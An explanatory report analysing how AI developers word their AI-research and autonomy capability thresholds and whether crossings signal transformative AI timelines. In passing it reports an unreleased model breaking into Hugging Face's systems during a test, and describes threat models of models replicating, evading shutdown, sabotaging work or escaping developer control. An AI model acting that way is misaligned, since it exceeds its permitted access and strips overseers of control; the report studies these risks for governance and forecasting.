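# AI Research Automation and Autonomy Thresholds as Evidence About Transformative AI Timelines

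## What the thresholds are, and the claim about transformative AI

A capability threshold is a written description of something an AI model might become able to do, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon or doing the work of an AI researcher. The developer commits to further safeguards or further assessment once a model reaches the threshold. Companies that build the most advanced models publish these thresholds in policies generally called safety frameworks, and with major releases they report whether the new model has crossed any of them.

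Some thresholds concern weapons and hacking, and others concern AI research and autonomy. An AI research threshold describes a model that automates or accelerates AI development, and an autonomy threshold describes one that acts for long periods, or sustains and copies itself, without human help. The question is whether an outside observer can use the crossing of an AI research or autonomy threshold to judge how close the world is to transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, and whether such a crossing is better evidence than the crossing of a weapons threshold.

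### How a safety framework works

The core of a framework is a conditional promise that if a model has capability X, the developer will have protections Y in place, delaying release or even development if necessary. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, presented such promises as a way to prepare for dangers without slowing new technology more than necessary. People can agree on what to do when a capability arrives even if they disagree about when that will be.

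METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and the AI company Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, and nine of them used capability thresholds. These thresholds most commonly covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's Code of Practice commits its signatories to defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. A developer whose model reaches the top tier must therefore define a new one, so the list of thresholds partly depends on what models can already do.

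OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI first runs automated tests that stand in for the capability and are usually easier to run than a direct test of it. For each test it has set an indicative threshold in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached the capability. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" with outside experts or laboratory studies. This decision, called the determination, rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence rather than on a score alone.

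If a model is found to have reached a threshold, the group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its users and guarding its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, overseen by a board committee. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from a model after its release.

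### Three naming systems

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards numbered by how strict they are, not by how intelligent the model is. The capability thresholds have separate labels, such as CBRN-3 for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and AI R&D-4 for automated AI research. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, mainly to guard against people with modest resources who might seek chemical or biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). It had left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry.

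OpenAI tracks three categories (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI Self-Improvement) and sets two levels in each. At High, a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before release. At Critical, the model opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent, and safeguards must also be in place during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to be placed at Critical, for cybersecurity, in September 2026.

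Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They are part of its Frontier Safety Framework, which dates from May 2024 and reached version 3.1 in April 2026. The company identifies the main paths by which a model could cause a disaster, then sets each level at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one. The September 2025 version grouped the levels into three categories: misuse, machine learning research, and misalignment, where a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend.

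All three companies built these systems to trigger safeguards, not to measure general intelligence. OpenAI, for example, tracks a category if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what older tools allow, and either immediate or irreversible. The criteria do not include how broad a model's abilities are. In 2025 OpenAI left out persuasion because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and moved nuclear weapons to a lower tier, partly because nobody can study them fully outside classified settings. A forecaster who treats a crossed threshold as evidence about the future of AI is therefore using it for a purpose the companies did not intend. The inference may still be right, but it needs a separate argument.

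Most weapons thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with other available tools. If 5 in 100 novices finish a laboratory task with a search engine and 15 in 100 finish it with a model's help, the model has tripled their chances, but 85 in 100 still fail. Uplift depends on who is using the model and what it is compared with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, a new model can provide large uplift while offering little that last year's model did not.

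### Transformative AI and AGI

The term "transformative AI" comes from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it for AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or ...". Open Philanthropy stressed in a separate note that it meant a much larger change than people have in mind when they speak of "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution".

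Because the short definition leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a longer one that AI could satisfy in any of three ways. First, AI could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. This bears directly on AI research thresholds, because a model that fully automated AI research would partly meet this condition, though the resulting technology would still have to drive the transition. Second, AI could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages. Third, a technology built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could be the main driver of the transition. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more, but warned that no data justified confidence about the date.

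In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal propose studying the technology's effects on growth, income and power. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If it normally grows by 1 percent a year, it doubles in about 70 years, whereas at 3 to 5 percent it doubles in 14 to 23 years. This definition is easier to check than Karnofsky's, but economists could confirm the change from statistics only after it had begun.

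Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* (2023) entry contrasts this with transformative AI, which is defined by its effect on the world. Either could come without the other, at least for a while. A system that was superb at a few sciences and poor at everything else might transform the economy. A system that matched people at every intellectual task might be held back for years by physical experiments, regulatory approval and the pace at which people adopt new tools. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* singles out these constraints from the work of the economist Ben Jones. So when OpenAI greeted GPT-6 Astra as the start of an "AGI era", in the words of TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026),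 it was describing the model's abilities, which left open how much the model would change the economy.

### The claim and its two grounds

In its strongest form, the claim is that forecasters should expect transformative AI much sooner when a developer determines, on good evidence, that a model can automate much of AI research or run long projects unaided, but should hardly change their estimates when a developer determines that a model gives a novice real help with a biological or chemical weapon. In terms of probability, the claim is that a model is much more likely to cross the AI research threshold if transformative AI is a few years away than if it is decades away, while it is about as likely to cross the weapons threshold in either case. The claim does not rank the thresholds by danger, since help with a pandemic pathogen could be the more urgent problem and still be poor evidence about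 timing.

One reason for the claim is that a model that does AI research helps build its successor, unlike a model that helps with a weapon. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it made AI Self-Improvement a tracked category in 2025, citing the risk of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". The other reason is that research requires choosing a problem, writing and fixing code, running experiments, noticing when a result is wrong and keeping all of this on course for weeks. A model could pass many tests of biological knowledge without that persistence.

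One of these arguments can hold when the other fails. AI research happens on computers and its results can often be scored, so a model might master it and remain weak at work that depends on physical presence or human relationships. In that case the argument from breadth fails, but the causal argument may still hold. If a shortage of computing power holds back AI progress more than a shortage of researchers does, automation could show impressive breadth without speeding up progress much. The case for treating autonomy thresholds as evidence depends almost entirely on the argument from breadth and persistence, because a model's ability to copy itself to another server does not by itself speed up research.

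Several authors have argued for something close to the claim. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capabilities that should trigger precautions. AI that can do research on its own might create risks in many fields, but he listed only AI research, reasoning that one capability can serve as "a good proxy or early warning sign" for others. This comes close to treating AI research as an indicator of general research ability. But he was writing about catastrophe rather than forecasting, and two of his six capabilities concern chemical and biological weapons.

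MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI research labour could bring a century of technical progress in less than ten years. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes shifting computing power and talent away from the riskiest research when automated AI research crosses set thresholds. In November 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI Self-Improvement, according to the company's own report, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

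### Vague wording and self-assessment

The main doubt is about the thresholds themselves. Even people who know the field well disagree about what the use of AI in research signifies. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says that some observers see it as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see it as "a mundane extension of existing software tools". If a threshold is loosely worded, both groups can cite the same crossing as support for their view.

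Karnofsky complained in 2024 that company thresholds left a lot of room for interpretation, and that the tests behind them were much easier than the feats they stood for. An easy test is informative when a model fails it, because a model that cannot answer questions about a pathogen surely cannot guide someone through making it, but the test provides little information once models pass. Anthropic's models reached that point in biology when they passed most of the quick tests. Those passes did not prove the models were dangerous, and the results of a long laboratory trial were ambiguous. Anthropic concluded that thresholds set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and it applied the safeguards anyway where it could not rule a capability out. Such a precautionary designation reflects the limits of the tests as much as the model's ability, so a forecaster who treats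 it as a clear threshold crossing will read too much into it.

AI research thresholds also have this problem. In its February 2026 log entry, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The people making those assessments also work for the company that wants to release the model. The company has a reason to set the bar high, because crossing it brings costly safeguards, but also a reason to set it low, because a crossing advertises a powerful product. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which motive is stronger in a given case. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged that the new framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally do not state how sure the company must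 be that the safeguards work.

Outside checks are partial. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers its models pose. Anthropic's policy now requires external review of these reports in certain circumstances, and the company appoints the reviewers. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to approve the choice of reviewers and to request a review itself.

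## How the AI research thresholds are worded

Outsiders can check a developer's determination only if the threshold's wording makes clear what counts as crossing it. Developers have used two kinds of criterion in their AI research thresholds. A replacement criterion is met when a model could do the job of a specified worker or a whole staff. A progress criterion is met when AI is improving at a specified pace, however people and machines divide the work. A model that meets a replacement criterion has shown much of the breadth and persistence that research demands, but AI may still be improving at its old pace. Some thresholds join the two with "or", and outsiders cannot interpret a crossing of such a threshold until the developer explains which criterion the model met.

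### Anthropic's first threshold and its division

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, set the company's first AI research threshold. A model would cross it by either fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic feared that such a model could bring advances faster than the company could evaluate their risks. It also thought the ability might be an early warning that models could automate research in other fields. These reasons resemble the causal argument and the argument from breadth, but Anthropic gave them as reasons for caution and made no forecast.

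The word "fully" makes the replacement criterion hard to meet. A model that did nine-tenths of a junior researcher's work but needed a colleague's help with the rest would fall short, even if it had already changed how the laboratory worked. "Entry-level" makes the criterion easier to meet, since junior staff seldom set the direction of research, and "remote-only" excludes physical work. The standard also changes over time because it is tied to a real job. As new researchers hand more of their coding to models, their job becomes assigning and checking that work, and a model would have to do that job to replace them. Anthropic put no limit on cost, so a model that did the work at ten times the salary would still have qualified.

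For the progress criterion, Anthropic used effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. If a new training method gives a model the performance that would otherwise take ten times the computation, effective compute rises tenfold. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the best models grew about 35 times a year between early 2018 and early 2024. It multiplied annual growth rates of 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms, and 3 for improvements made after the main training run. Dramatic acceleration meant two years of growth at that pace within one year, or 35 × 35 = 1,225 times, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

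The last of the three rates, for improvements after training, was an informal estimate, and the result is sensitive to it. If it had been 2 instead of 3, average annual growth would have been about 23.5 times and the threshold about 550. The numerical test also covered any rise in the effective compute of the world's most capable model, whatever the cause, so a surge in spending on chips could have helped to meet it. The threshold was supposed to be about what a model could cause.

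In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the replacement criterion for AI R&D-4 and the progress criterion for AI R&D-5. At AI R&D-4, the company had to apply its ASL-3 security standard and make a written case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. At AI R&D-5, it needed at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop governments from stealing the model, and it expected to need a similar written case.

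The split made crossings easier to interpret, because Anthropic would now have to name the criterion that a model had met. The numbering did not mean that models would cross AI R&D-4 first. A model that made senior researchers much faster but could not do all of a junior researcher's job might have reached AI R&D-5 before AI R&D-4.

### Anthropic's three wordings of 2026

Anthropic dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026, two weeks after admitting that the threshold was becoming hard to rule out. Version 3.0 has a single threshold for systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as AI, energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, which suits the strengths of current models and is easier to assess. The working test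 was whether a model could "compress two years" of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Anthropic moved the concern about misaligned models from AI R&D-4 to a separate threshold, which covers sabotage by AI systems that companies rely on heavily and does not mention replacing a researcher. Anyone using Anthropic's determinations to track the automation of research therefore lost the lower of two markers just as models were approaching it. Anthropic said it rewrote the policy partly because its thresholds were ambiguous and partly because the strictest safeguards would be difficult to meet alone. It also noted in the new policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be worth adding.

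Readers soon found that the phrase about compressing two years into one could mean either that AI's overall capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it meant overall capabilities. On its website, Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged that some of the changes to the threshold were substantive.

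Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model can again cross the threshold by replacing workers, but it must now be able to substitute for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. A model can also cross the threshold if the rate of AI progress doubles, or is expected to double, and Anthropic finds it plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power. The 2024 test did not require this, so faster progress from spending on chips could have counted.

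The April version also changed the baseline. Anthropic had been comparing progress with the average for 2018 to 2024, a past rate that analysts can measure at least roughly. It now compared progress with the rate it would expect if AI were making no significant contribution to research. Nobody can observe that rate, because every leading laboratory uses AI. Any estimate depends on how fast the remaining human-led work would have gone, and careful analysts could disagree widely about that.

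In July, Anthropic addressed another problem with the expected rate. Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year and would now grow only threefold without AI, because human researchers have used up the easier ideas, but AI keeps it growing ninefold. On the logarithmic scale used for effective compute, AI has doubled the rate of progress, because ninefold growth would take two years without it. An outsider would see no change in the growth rate, but under the April wording, this could have counted as crossing the threshold.

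Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, rules it out. Progress must now be double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly. In the example, effective compute would have to grow 81-fold in a year. Anthropic must also think that continuing the trend is likely to bring still greater acceleration. In April, the policy required only that this could happen.

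The company said the threshold should capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI at an increasing pace, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, crossing the threshold through the progress criterion is stronger evidence that transformative AI is near, because the acceleration has to be visible against the historical record. The wording also makes it less reassuring if the threshold isn't crossed, because AI could be doing most of the research, and progress could depend on it entirely, while the overall rate of progress stayed the same.

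The consequences of a crossing also changed in 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic previously promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them. It still promises that, if it has a model over the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It makes a similar promise if all its competitors in this position have strong protections. Otherwise it plans measures such as logging and analysing all critical development work, and it must seek outside review of any risk report whose public version omits important information. Declaring a crossing may therefore have less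 serious consequences for Anthropic than it would have had in 2025, which somewhat weakens the motive to avoid declaring one.

### Why doubling productivity need not double progress

Anthropic illustrates the difference between productivity and progress with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple the computing power they use for training and improve their algorithms enough to get three times as much out of each unit of it. Effective compute then grows 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two. Doubling the rate of progress therefore means achieving 81-fold growth in one year. Doubling the yearly growth from 9-fold to 18-fold would speed up progress by only about 30 percent.

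Now suppose that every researcher becomes twice as productive. At best, algorithms improve twice as fast, gaining a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 in a year. But faster researchers do not by themselves give the company more chips, so computing power still grows only by a factor of 3. The total gain is 3 × 9 = 27, or a year and a half of normal progress in one year. To reach 81 while computing power grows at its normal rate, algorithms would have to improve by a factor of 27, which normally takes three years.

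Even 1.5 is probably too high, because researchers need computing power to run experiments, and twice as much research effort would have to share the same machines. As an illustration, suppose the pace of algorithmic progress rose with the square root of research effort. Doubling productivity would then speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.41 and overall progress by a factor of 1.21, and tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take nine times the effort. Any other form of diminishing returns to effort would also make the overall speedup from doubling productivity less than 1.5.

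The required speedup is slightly lower under Anthropic's own breakdown of progress from 2018 to 2024, because computing power made up a smaller share of the total. With computing power still growing 4.2-fold a year, the other two sources of improvement would have to advance about 2.7 times as fast as before to double the overall rate. AI could also speed up the supply of computing power, for instance by designing better chips or earning the company more money to buy them, but those gains would take longer.

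A laboratory whose researchers had doubled their output could therefore still be well short of Anthropic's progress criterion, but it would have crossed the threshold if the February wording is read as referring to productivity.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI defines its lower level, High in AI Self-Improvement, by how much a model helps researchers, and does not require it to replace anyone. A model reaches this level if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model could fail at tasks that a good engineer finds easy and still qualify if other strengths, such as writing code far faster than any person, made its overall benefit as large.

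This makes the standard flexible but hard to check. OpenAI does not explain how to measure the benefit of an assistant, or whether a large gain for some researchers can make up for a small gain for others. The 2024 baseline at least stays fixed, so the company cannot keep raising the standard as its researchers get used to better tools. Even a model that clearly crossed the High threshold would imply only a modest change in the pace of progress. If an assistant for every researcher doubled total research effort, the square-root illustration would again give a speed-up of about 1.21.

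OpenAI treats High as a sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate". At this level it requires only tighter security as a safeguard, though it expects to have made significant progress by then on the larger investments that Critical will require. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman judged that the High threshold was not too high, because models below it are not frightening in this category. That supports using High as an early safety trigger, and suggests that forecasters should not treat it as a sign of imminent transformation.

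A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold when it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators is enough. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that this pace continues for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like that from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

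A model could meet one indicator without meeting the other. People working with very good AI tools might achieve a fivefold speed-up while still making the important decisions, and the model would count as Critical even though research was not fully automated. Conversely, a superhuman research scientist might spend much of its time waiting for experiments to finish and speed up progress by far less than five times. A forecaster would want to know which indicator had been met, because a fivefold speed-up would show that AI was already improving much faster, while a superhuman agent's effect on the pace would still be unknown.

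### Which OpenAI wording applied in November 2026

OpenAI's current High and Critical thresholds date from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document about its legal obligations in May 2026. On 18 August it announced a rewrite of the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

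Two developments had led OpenAI to this view. During a test, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early evidence also suggested that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents both as signs of growing risk. Both concern hacking, and neither gives an obvious reason to redefine self-improvement. The measures Constantin described were safeguards, including a pause of about two weeks in some training and new monitoring that adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed.

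When OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, it still directed readers to the April 2025 framework. In November it placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High for AI Self-Improvement. It probably used the April 2025 wording, under which High means the equivalent of an engineering assistant for every researcher. This is an inference from the dates, and OpenAI could have changed the definition of High between September and November.

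### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had two levels for machine learning research. At the lower level, a model could significantly speed up research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. At the higher level, it could automate the whole AI research process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Tripling algorithmic progress is equivalent to Anthropic's doubling of overall progress in Anthropic's example, where chips and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain. Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress raises the combined gain from 9 to 81 (3 × 27), and so does doubling the overall pace (9 × 9).

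Google DeepMind had removed the number from the lower level by September 2025. That level then described a model that has been used to accelerate AI development and has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The company did not quantify "substantially" or specify the historical period. Its other level, for automation, describes a model that can fully do the work of any team of Google researchers working to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost as the team. This is a much higher bar than Anthropic's old standard of an entry-level researcher, because "any team" includes the most specialised ones.

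The table compares the wordings by the kind of criterion they use.

| Threshold | Kind of criterion | Speed-up factor | Baseline | What crossing requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Replace an entry-level researcher, or faster progress | 2 | Average rate, early 2018 to early 2024 | At least ASL-3 security; a case about misaligned goals expected |
| Anthropic AI R&D-4, March 2025 | Replace an entry-level researcher | None | None | ASL-3 security and a case about misaligned goals |
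| Anthropic AI R&D-5, March 2025 | Faster progress | 2 | Average rate, early 2018 to early 2024 | At least ASL-4 security; a case about misaligned goals expected |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Faster progress | 2 | 2018 to 2024 | Planned company measures; delay only in some competitive situations |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Replace the entire research staff, or faster progress | 2 | Expected rate without significant AI contributions | As in February |
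| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replace the entire research staff, or faster progress | 2 | Expected rate without AI, and the fastest extended rate before AI contributed | As in February |
| OpenAI High, April 2025 | Help equal to an engineer for every researcher | None | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | High-standard security |
| OpenAI Critical, April 2025 | Superhuman research scientist, or faster progress | 5 | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Halt development until safeguards are specified |
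| Google DeepMind acceleration level, September 2025 (version 3.1 followed in April 2026) | Faster progress | "Substantial", no figure | Historical rates, no period given | Stronger security and a safety review |
| Google DeepMind automation level, September 2025 (version 3.1 followed in April 2026) | Replace any AI research team at similar cost | None | None | Stronger security and a safety review |

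The speed-up factors in the table can't be compared directly. OpenAI's factor of 5 applies to the time between model generations and uses a single year, 2024, as its baseline. Anthropic's factor of 2 applies to overall capabilities and has had three baselines since 2024. If progress in 2024 was faster than the 2018 to 2024 average, the gap between the companies' progress criteria is even wider than 5 to 2. The replacement criteria also range from one junior employee to the entire research staff. Headlines that a company's model has "crossed the AI research threshold" could therefore refer to events years apart.

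### Late triggers and an undefined unit

Anyone relying on OpenAI's fivefold criterion for early warning of rapid AI progress would get it after much of that progress had happened. If AI progress ran at three times its 2024 pace for a year, it would produce three years' worth of advances without meeting the criterion. At the full fivefold pace, OpenAI would still have to wait several months to confirm that the speed-up was lasting. During a three-month wait, models would advance by 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate, or about three generations at four weeks each.

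The criterion also doesn't define a generation. OpenAI's example treats four weeks as a fifth of the time from o1 to o3, which implies that the step took about 20 weeks. That fits the roughly 19 weeks between the full release of o1 in December 2024 and the release of o3 in April 2025. But OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 that December, 14 weeks later. The release of o3 came 31 weeks after the preview of o1. A fifth of a generation is therefore anything from about three weeks to six, depending on the dates chosen. The size of the improvement is also undefined, because companies decide which models deserve a new name, and OpenAI doesn't specify a test score that a new generation must reach.

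OpenAI's framework partly addresses the complaint about lateness. The company labels the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator, pairs it with one meant to come earlier, and placed the High threshold below both so that preparations would start in time. But the earlier indicator, a superhuman research scientist, is the vaguest part of the definition. OpenAI does not explain whether the system must outperform an average scientist or the best one, in how many areas, or at what cost. On the missing unit, Anthropic's effective compute shows that a more precise measure is possible, but it rested partly on an informal estimate, and Anthropic no longer ties its threshold to a specific figure.

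Anthropic's threshold has a milder version of the timing problem. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR said that AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated, and that this could add to the danger. It recommended that Anthropic report more evidence that gives advance notice. The progress criterion covers part of this concern, since a doubling counts even if people still do some of the research, and Anthropic may act on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. However, an expected doubling is still the company's own forecast, and a 1.5-fold acceleration would not meet the criterion even though it would fit six years of progress into four.

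## Thresholds for autonomous operation

Developers set autonomy thresholds before they set separate thresholds for AI research, and with a different danger in mind. They feared a model that could copy itself to other machines, get the money or computing power to keep running, and adapt when people tried to shut it down. Specialists call this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. Such a model could escape its developer's control even if AI progress in general were slow, so the threshold served to warn of that danger rather than to forecast AI progress.

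### From replication to software tasks

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, included a test for early signs of this ability. A model that passed at least half of a set of tasks related to replication would fail the safety check and need ASL-3 safeguards. To pass a task, it had to succeed in only 10 percent of its attempts.

The low pass mark made sense for an alarm because an escaping model might need to succeed only once. A model that succeeds at a task 10 percent of the time has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But a model could have set off the alarm while being nowhere near able to support itself. If an escape required five such tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, a model with a 10 percent success rate would complete the sequence, on average, once in 100,000 tries.

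In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the test with a checkpoint, which a model would reach when it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Looking back on the policy's first year, Anthropic gave the same duration for the old benchmark, "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours", and reported that its staff had already replaced the policy's placeholder tasks with others that they thought assessed that benchmark better.

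The larger change was that reaching the checkpoint no longer automatically required stricter safeguards. Instead, it prompted closer evaluation of the model and faster preparation of stronger protections. Anthropic now treated general autonomy as a stage on the way to more dangerous abilities, and it tied the safeguards to one of those abilities, automated AI research. Software tasks are also practical to test with, because testers can score them automatically and time people doing the same work. However, a model could reach the new checkpoint without showing any ability to acquire resources or evade a shutdown, which had been the original concern.

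### OpenAI's Model Autonomy category

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in draft in December 2023, defined four levels of model autonomy. At Low, a model could help with general tasks but could not act reliably as an independent agent. At Medium, it could act by itself but could not combine its actions to finish complex, open-ended work in unfamiliar settings. At High, it could carry out new machine learning tasks in a company's working code that would be a significant step towards improving itself.

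A model could reach the Critical level by surviving and replicating in the outside world with minimal instruction, by breaking out of its developer's systems, or by conducting AI research with no human help. Only the last would speed up AI progress directly, so a forecaster could have learned little about timing from a report that gave only the level. OpenAI applied the argument from breadth to replication, arguing that a model able to survive by itself could probably make and follow plans in many areas, from running scams to acquiring resources.

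OpenAI split the category in April 2025. It put AI research under AI Self-Improvement and moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to a lower tier for further study, which also included nuclear weapons, because the two did not yet meet all its criteria for tracking. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had a level for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself. The company similarly replaced that level later with levels for misalignment.

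Outside testers still checked for the original danger, "rogue replication". In November 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for this and for automated AI research, and judged the model low-risk on both.

The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face gives some support to those who wanted to keep a threshold of this kind, because it is now harder to argue that escape was too speculative to track. But OpenAI's account concerns unauthorised access, which is only one part of what the 2023 thresholds covered. To escape, a model that breaks into a computer must also keep itself running there.

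### How time horizon works

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of autonomy now that the replication tests are gone. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes.

METR first has people attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time, and for some it relies on an expert's estimate. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. In its simplest form the curve is

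P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours and β is 1. It should then succeed at 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* clarifies that a two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the work, not how long a model can run by itself. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not imply a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed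 results on the rest.

The human times also come from METR testers who are skilled professionals but lack the background that an employee has after months on a project. Such an employee might finish an eight-hour task in the suite much faster, so a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do the work that the employee does in a day.

### What the estimates show

METR's time horizon estimates rose quickly between the summer of 2025 and early 2026. In November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, only slightly longer than GPT-5's. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that forecast was much too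 conservative.

On METR's scale, the best models entered the two-to-eight-hour band of Anthropic's checkpoint in mid-2025 and left it by February 2026. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic asked for "a wide range" of tasks and a model can reach METR's 50 percent mark while failing many of them. Still, Anthropic had meant the checkpoint as advance warning, and it stayed informative for well under a year.

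The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been inside the band or far above it. METR had too few long tasks to be more precise. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, up from 14. Once a model solves most of those, few tasks remain for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. Since May METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

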